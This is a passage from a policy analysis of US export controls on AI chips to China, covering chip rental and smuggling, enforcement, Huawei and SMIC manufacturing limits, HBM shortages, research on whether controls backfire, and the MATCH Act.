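The Remote Access Security Act, the proposal aimed at rental, would let BIS require a licence for remote use of a controlled chip, instead of having to regulate rental through the sale of the hardware. This could close the gap for data centres in the United States and give the November rule a firmer legal basis. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. Patel and colleagues expect it or something similar to advance, and worry that politicians haven't thought through the consequences for American companies.

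The main weakness of a rule restricting overseas chip rental would be the difficulty of identifying customers. A Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary, a reseller or a newly registered firm in a third country. The cloud provider sees a name, a payment and some encrypted traffic. It can reasonably demand proof of who owns the business from anyone who wants thousands of chips, because there are few such customers, but someone who rents fifty chips from each of many providers will be much harder to notice.

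All these measures depend on BIS having staff to follow up on what they reveal. In 2025 it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 per cent for the 2026 fiscal year, to $235 million, but that budget also covers controls on every other kind of sensitive export. BIS must now also handle licences for five more countries, monthly reports from sellers and applications from existing data centres. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether it has the capacity.

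A simple calculation shows how much enforcement smuggling can withstand. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that servers with eight B200s sold in China for about 50 per cent more than in the United States. Suppose a smuggler loses the full cost of any shipment that officials seize, and has no other expenses. If m is the markup and p is the chance of seizure, the smuggler breaks even when

(1 − p)(1 + m) = 1, or p = m / (1 + m)

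With a markup of 50 per cent, officials would have to seize one shipment in three to make smuggling unprofitable, and there is no evidence that they seize close to that share. Prosecutions deter smugglers more than seizures do, partly because they carry the threat of prison. Smugglers can also raise their prices as the risk increases, so stricter enforcement may make chips scarcer and more expensive in China without ending the trade.

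### Failure or poor enforcement

Critics cite the leaks as proof that the controls don't work, while supporters cite them as proof that Washington never seriously enforced the controls. The share of chips that Chinese companies obtain by smuggling and rental, relative to what they would have bought with no controls, bears on both claims. If that share is close to 100 per cent, the controls only raise costs, but if it is 20 per cent, they work fairly well.

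Nobody has measured the share of Chinese demand that smuggling and rental meet, but the $11 billion of servers SemiAnalysis found in the trade statistics is 22 per cent of Huang's $50 billion estimate of the Chinese market. If SemiAnalysis has found only half of the smuggling, the share rises to 44 per cent, and rental would add to it. The share would also be larger if Huang, who sells these chips, has overestimated the market. SemiAnalysis's evidence of massive smuggling is nevertheless consistent with controls that keep out about half of the chips China wants.

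Chinese developers still complain of a shortage, which suggests that they can't get as many chips as they want from smugglers, even at 50 per cent above the American price. If they could, the controls would amount to a tax. The same money would buy two-thirds as many chips, which by the arithmetic in the previous section would delay Chinese developers by only two to three months.

Better enforcement could significantly widen the American lead. If Grunewald is right that almost half of China's computing power comes from smuggling and remote access, stopping both completely would nearly double the American advantage in computing power. That would add about three to five months to a lead that most estimates put at four to nine months. The total would exceed the low end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for only if both figures were near the top of their ranges. The actual gain would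 be smaller, because no government stops smuggling completely.

Customs data from the coming year can be used to test whether poor enforcement was the problem. If it was, the average price of servers shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia to China should fall back towards its pre-2026 level, and no other country should take their place. If expensive servers keep arriving by new routes, the leaks are harder to stop than supporters of the controls believe. The test may not work, because smugglers now know that analysts are watching the data and may declare their goods differently, and China could stop publishing it.

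## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

A Chinese company that can't license, smuggle or rent Nvidia chips may buy from Huawei instead. Critics say the controls therefore backfire, because these sales give Huawei money and experience that help it build better chips, until China no longer needs Nvidia. A May 2026 assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that every tightening of the controls led China to put more state money into domestic chipmaking, according to Foreign Policy in Focus.

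Chinese chipmakers are earning more. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC, which makes most of those chips, saw its quarterly revenue reach $3 billion for the first time in the spring, and its profit nearly tripled. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) attributes this to a captive market for AI chips that American sanctions created.

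Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. They add that money can't buy China the advanced chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it most lacks, because the United States and its allies restrict those too. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that the controls on machines have kept SMIC at 7-nanometre technology, which limits how far Huawei can advance.

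The two sides largely discuss different controls. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Chinese ones, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many China can make. When supply is the limit, extra demand mostly raises prices, and this seems to have happened in 2026. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity, and it raised its prices. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. Higher profits can pay for new factories, but those take years to build, and chipmakers must find suppliers willing to sell them the machines.

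Huawei isn't short of research money either. It spent about $25 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly a fifth of its revenue. Spending the same share of its AI chip revenue on research would add only $2.4 billion. AI developers give Huawei experience of how its chips fail, which it can't easily buy. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. By October 2026, DeepSeek was helping to shape the design of Huawei's future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. DeepSeek would probably have had little reason to do this if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted, so the argument that the controls backfire is strongest for software and design.

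### Huawei's chips in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. The best of them, the Ascend 950DT, has half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100 and about the same memory bandwidth. Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT on 4-bit numbers. Adjusted for chip speed, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, under 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

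Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for running models. Assuming prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its new system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, although data travelling between distant chips in Huawei's system has to share connections and may be delayed.

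*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-backed Global Times, reports that Huawei has moved up its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. But Epoch AI expects the speed gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips to widen to about 17 times in 2027, because Nvidia's next generations improve faster. It doesn't expect Huawei to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, until the end of 2028.

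### Fine lines from older machines

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer, and the wavelength of its light limits how fine the pattern can be. The smallest spacing from one line to the next is

spacing = 2 × k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines, the older kind, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.28, they can print lines 80 nanometres apart. Extreme ultraviolet machines use 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives 23.

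SMIC's most advanced process, called N+3, puts the tiny ridges that form its transistors about 32 nanometres apart, although SMIC has only the older machines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor and worked out how:

1. Print lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. Coat them with a thin film, etch the film away except on the sides of each line, and remove the original lines. Two lines remain for each one printed, 64 nanometres apart.
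3. Do the same again, which leaves lines 32 nanometres apart.

SMIC then needs further exposures to cut the lines to shape, and each must align with the others to within a few nanometres. The extra steps take more machine time and create more chances for defects. Tom's Hardware cites a JPMorgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, while TSMC would need about three for similar technology.

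Ahmad and Wagner compared SMIC's N+3 process with N6, a TSMC process that packs transistors about as densely and came out years earlier. TSMC could use the best Western equipment and SMIC couldn't, so the comparison gives some idea of how much the controls on machines hold SMIC back. SMIC needed a more complex and expensive process to reach a similar density. Huawei's processor performed about as well as those in the best Android phones from three years earlier, though some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs.

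Defects hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, the share of working chips of area A is

yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70 per cent. The same density of defects gives these results for larger pieces of silicon, on a wafer 300 millimetres across and ignoring waste at the edges:

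| Area (square millimetres) | Yield | Working pieces per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 137 (phone processor) | 70% | 361 |
| 400 (half an Ascend 950) | 35% | 62 |
| 665 (half an Ascend 910C) | 18% | 19 |

Each Ascend chip has two dies, the pieces cut from a silicon wafer. A wafer would provide enough dies for 31 Ascend 950s but only nine 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more chips from each wafer when it moved production from TSMC to SMIC.

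Nobody outside the companies knows SMIC's true yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, double the share a year earlier, but many of those chips contained dies from TSMC. In December 2025 Bloomberg put the yield of the best chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, at about 20 per cent.

Poor yields probably aren't what limits Huawei, though. At 31 chips per wafer, its whole output for 2026 would take about 48,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so Huawei could get enough dies even if yields were several times worse. But manufacturing capacity is a more immediate constraint for Huawei's smaller rivals than the ability to design chips, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

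### Memory

Huawei's tightest limit is memory. China's memory makers had a record year in 2026, but none was making HBM in volume by late November, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Huawei has had to design its chips around whatever memory it can get. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 output by source:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
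| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

A third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and only 16 per cent have Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up this stock in 2026. Its estimate for smuggling is speculative because it is based on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

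Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and asked them to find it themselves. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes how smugglers exploit the rule that HBM packaged with a processor counts as part of the processor. A design firm makes processors too weak to need a licence, packaging companies attach foreign HBM to them, and couriers carry them from Hong Kong into mainland China. Workshops then melt the solder, keep the memory and throw the processors away. A Shenzhen broker said the price of one unit of HBM had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, and part of the price rise may come from the worldwide memory shortage. Even so, Huawei wouldn't ask customers to find Korean memory if it had enough Chinese HBM.

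The HBM shortage should ease, as CXMT, China's largest maker of this type of memory, may increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would let Huawei produce the equivalent of only about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million in 2030. This would still leave it far behind Nvidia, but it is several times the computing power OpenAI has today. The controls may therefore keep China behind for a long time, but may not hold it below any particular level of computing power for more than a few years.

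Huawei is also trying workarounds that it might not have tried so soon with access to better suppliers. According to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026), its researchers will present a custom form of HBM, made by bonding whole wafers together, in February 2027. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic circuits in a similar way, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer lines. US controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment. But stacking lowers yields, because both dies in a pair must work. If 70 per cent of phone-sized dies work, about half of all pairs do, but only 1 to 2 per cent of pairs work for dies of 800 square millimetres, unless Huawei can test the dies first and pair only the good ones. Its first AI chip with stacked logic isn't due until 2030.

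### Beijing's advice to buyers

The Chinese government has meanwhile discouraged companies from buying the American chips that US rules allow them to buy. In 2025 it told large technology companies to halt orders for the H20. That November, Reuters reported that data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign ones. In January 2026, as BIS opened the way for H200 exports, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip couldn't enter the country and that companies had been told to buy it only when necessary. Beijing must later have let some in, since Nvidia made licensed sales that autumn.

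Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" for H200s to China building its own chips, AsiaOne reported in November. That fits Beijing's policy, but Chinese companies probably still want the American chips, since sellers would hardly have applied to export millions of H200s and similar chips without interested buyers. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. The American conditions and the 25 per cent payment may also have put some buyers off.

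Beijing's guidance supports the objection that China can end its dependence on American chips whenever it chooses. It also weakens the backfire argument as a reason to sell, because Huawei would keep the market Beijing reserves for it even if the controls were lifted. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called Chinese self-reliance "an unstoppable trend" whether the United States tightened or eased its controls. Chinese state media have an obvious reason to publish that opinion, but the purchase guidance suggests that the government is serious about self-reliance.

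The controls may still have caused the guidance. Before 2022, Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips freely and Beijing did little to stop them. Quite possibly, the controls convinced Chinese leaders that American supply was unreliable, and no later offer can change their minds. In that case, the critics were right about the 2022 controls, and selling H200s now would do little to restore Chinese leaders' trust.

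In 2026 Huawei also had more orders than it had the capacity to fill, so imported H200s took little business from it. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity until the middle or second half of 2028. If he is right, American chip sales to China won't do much to hold Huawei back before then.

### What economists have found

The cleanest study of whether export controls hold back innovation, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines an earlier US rule, from 2007, that restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. The US government had drawn up a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18, so Chinese firms that imported the dropped products make a good comparison group for firms that imported the restricted ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared how innovation changed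 in the two groups and found that the controls significantly deterred it, though the effect varied by industry and firm size.

This is evidence against the backfire argument, but in 2007 China had fewer firms able to replace an American supplier than it does now, and Beijing had not yet made chips a national priority.

Research on the Entity List has produced conflicting results. One analysis found that Chinese firms filed fewer patents, and less-cited ones, after the United States listed them. Another found that listed firms, their industry peers and their Chinese suppliers all spent more on research and filed more patents, while their American suppliers lost profits. Chinese companies may file patents to attract subsidies or to show loyalty to government policy, so patent counts are a weak measure of progress. The Chinese suppliers' gains are more informative because they match what has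 happened to Huawei and SMIC. Huawei lost access to TSMC and had to accept worse chips, while SMIC gained a large customer.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests a different mechanism, in which some Chinese companies had less reason to innovate once they expected to sell less in America. It compares patent applications before and after US restrictions, in affected and unaffected fields, and at the US patent office and others. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 per cent relative to the comparison offices. A protected home market may make up for the weaker incentive, but patents filed abroad can't show whether it has.

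None of these studies isolates the effect of the chip controls since 2022. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, note that little empirical evidence exists even on how controls affect targeted firms' finances.

### Lost sales and retaliation

The controls have also hurt American suppliers. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by more than market movements would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion, and their profits and employment declined. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced those ties with new ones to customers or suppliers at home or in friendly countries.

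Critics fear that lost sales will also reduce research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no such effect from the recent controls. A more pessimistic study, Long's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, uses an economic model to estimate that American firms would lose about $77 billion of chip sales in the first year if the two countries stopped trading chips altogether. A complete halt would be far more drastic than the present controls, which do not cover most ordinary chips.

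Long opposes broad controls, but the model gives little support to the idea that they mainly benefit Chinese chipmakers. Of the $77 billion in business that American companies would lose, mainland Chinese firms would gain only about $9 billion. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, and European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms between $12 billion and $15 billion each. If Washington persuaded these allies to adopt the same restrictions, their firms might not be able to keep this business, and more of it would presumably go to Chinese firms.

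China has retaliated with controls on materials. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published new restrictions on lithography machines, Beijing announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, one day after BIS restricted HBM. Its licence requirements for seven rare earths in April 2025 were a response to American tariffs, not the chip controls. But in October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, Beijing announced a much wider rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value.

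China had copied the principle of the American foreign direct product rules, and it worked. The mutual suspension that November delayed both new rules. Anyone proposing new controls now has to consider that Beijing may respond the same way again and that the United States may have to back down.

### Allied machines and the MATCH Act

The reply to the backfire argument relies on the controls on chipmaking machines, and those controls depend on allies. Japan has required licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023, and the Netherlands has required them for ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines since September 2023. Chinese factories bought heavily while they could, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. SMIC therefore now has a stock of machines that an export ban cannot remove.

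The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would restrict those machines as well as new ones. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2026. The bill would require allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, extend the restrictions to older machines, and cover servicing, according to China Money Network's *Dutch Minister Heads to Washington to Challenge China Chip Restrictions* (2026). Servicing may matter most because lithography machines need regular adjustment and spare parts, and without ASML's engineers SMIC's yields would probably fall within months.

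Under the MATCH Act, ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, about a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, and other European governments worry that Washington would in effect be setting their export policy. On 9 December the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to argue against the bill.

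An indictment unsealed the day before had strengthened the bill's supporters. It alleges that a Chinese executive working for Megaspeed conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. China Money Network reported that Congress could vote within days, but IO+ reported a possible delay in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

The bill would restrict the machines that SMIC uses for repeated patterning, so it could reduce the supply of advanced Chinese chips more than another limit on Nvidia would. It also carries a bigger risk of backfiring, because Chinese toolmakers are closer to replacing ASML's older machines than its newest ones. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts Chinese lithography at about the 28-nanometre generation. A ban would force every Chinese chip factory to help its domestic suppliers improve, including factories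 that make ordinary chips for cars and washing machines and would otherwise have kept buying from ASML.

### China's chip industry without the controls

Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking depends on how fast it would have advanced without them. Without any controls, Huawei would probably still have its chips made in Taiwan. Until 2020 it was one of TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, among the first to use TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Huawei's AI chips would be much better, but SMIC would not have its most demanding customer. China would have more computing power and a less self-sufficient chip industry. Someone who wants to slow Chinese AI this decade and someone who worries about competition from Chinese factories in the 2030s could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the controls had worked.

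State spending gives a rough idea of the effect. China's national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first. At the same growth rate, the third would have raised about 300 billion yuan, but it raised some 44 billion ($6 billion) more. That would be consistent with a real but modest acceleration. The calculation leaves out local governments and state banks, and three rounds are weak evidence of a trend, particularly since the second may already reflect the restrictions on Huawei, which had begun by 2019.

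China has also progressed fastest where the controls are weakest. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) reports that Chinese factories do well in older types of chip and lag in lithography, precision measurement and the most advanced processes. One might expect the opposite if the controls were the main spur to progress, though the restricted technologies are also the hardest and so would have come last in any case.

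A fairer test would compare restricted and unrestricted machines that are similarly difficult to make. If the controls are driving the switch to Chinese tools, Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market should grow faster for the restricted machines. Wafer bonders are a useful unrestricted example. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced one in March 2026, when customers could still buy them from Europe. This suggests that substitution can happen without a ban, though fear of a future ban may have the same effect as an actual one.

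The most important evidence will come from extreme ultraviolet lithography. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret, six-year government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. The project appears to have started around the time the Dutch government, under American pressure, held back ASML's first sale of such a machine to SMIC. If the project succeeds, China will have an industry that it would probably not have built so soon had the sale gone through. SMIC will also have spent more than ten years without a machine it had been ready to buy.
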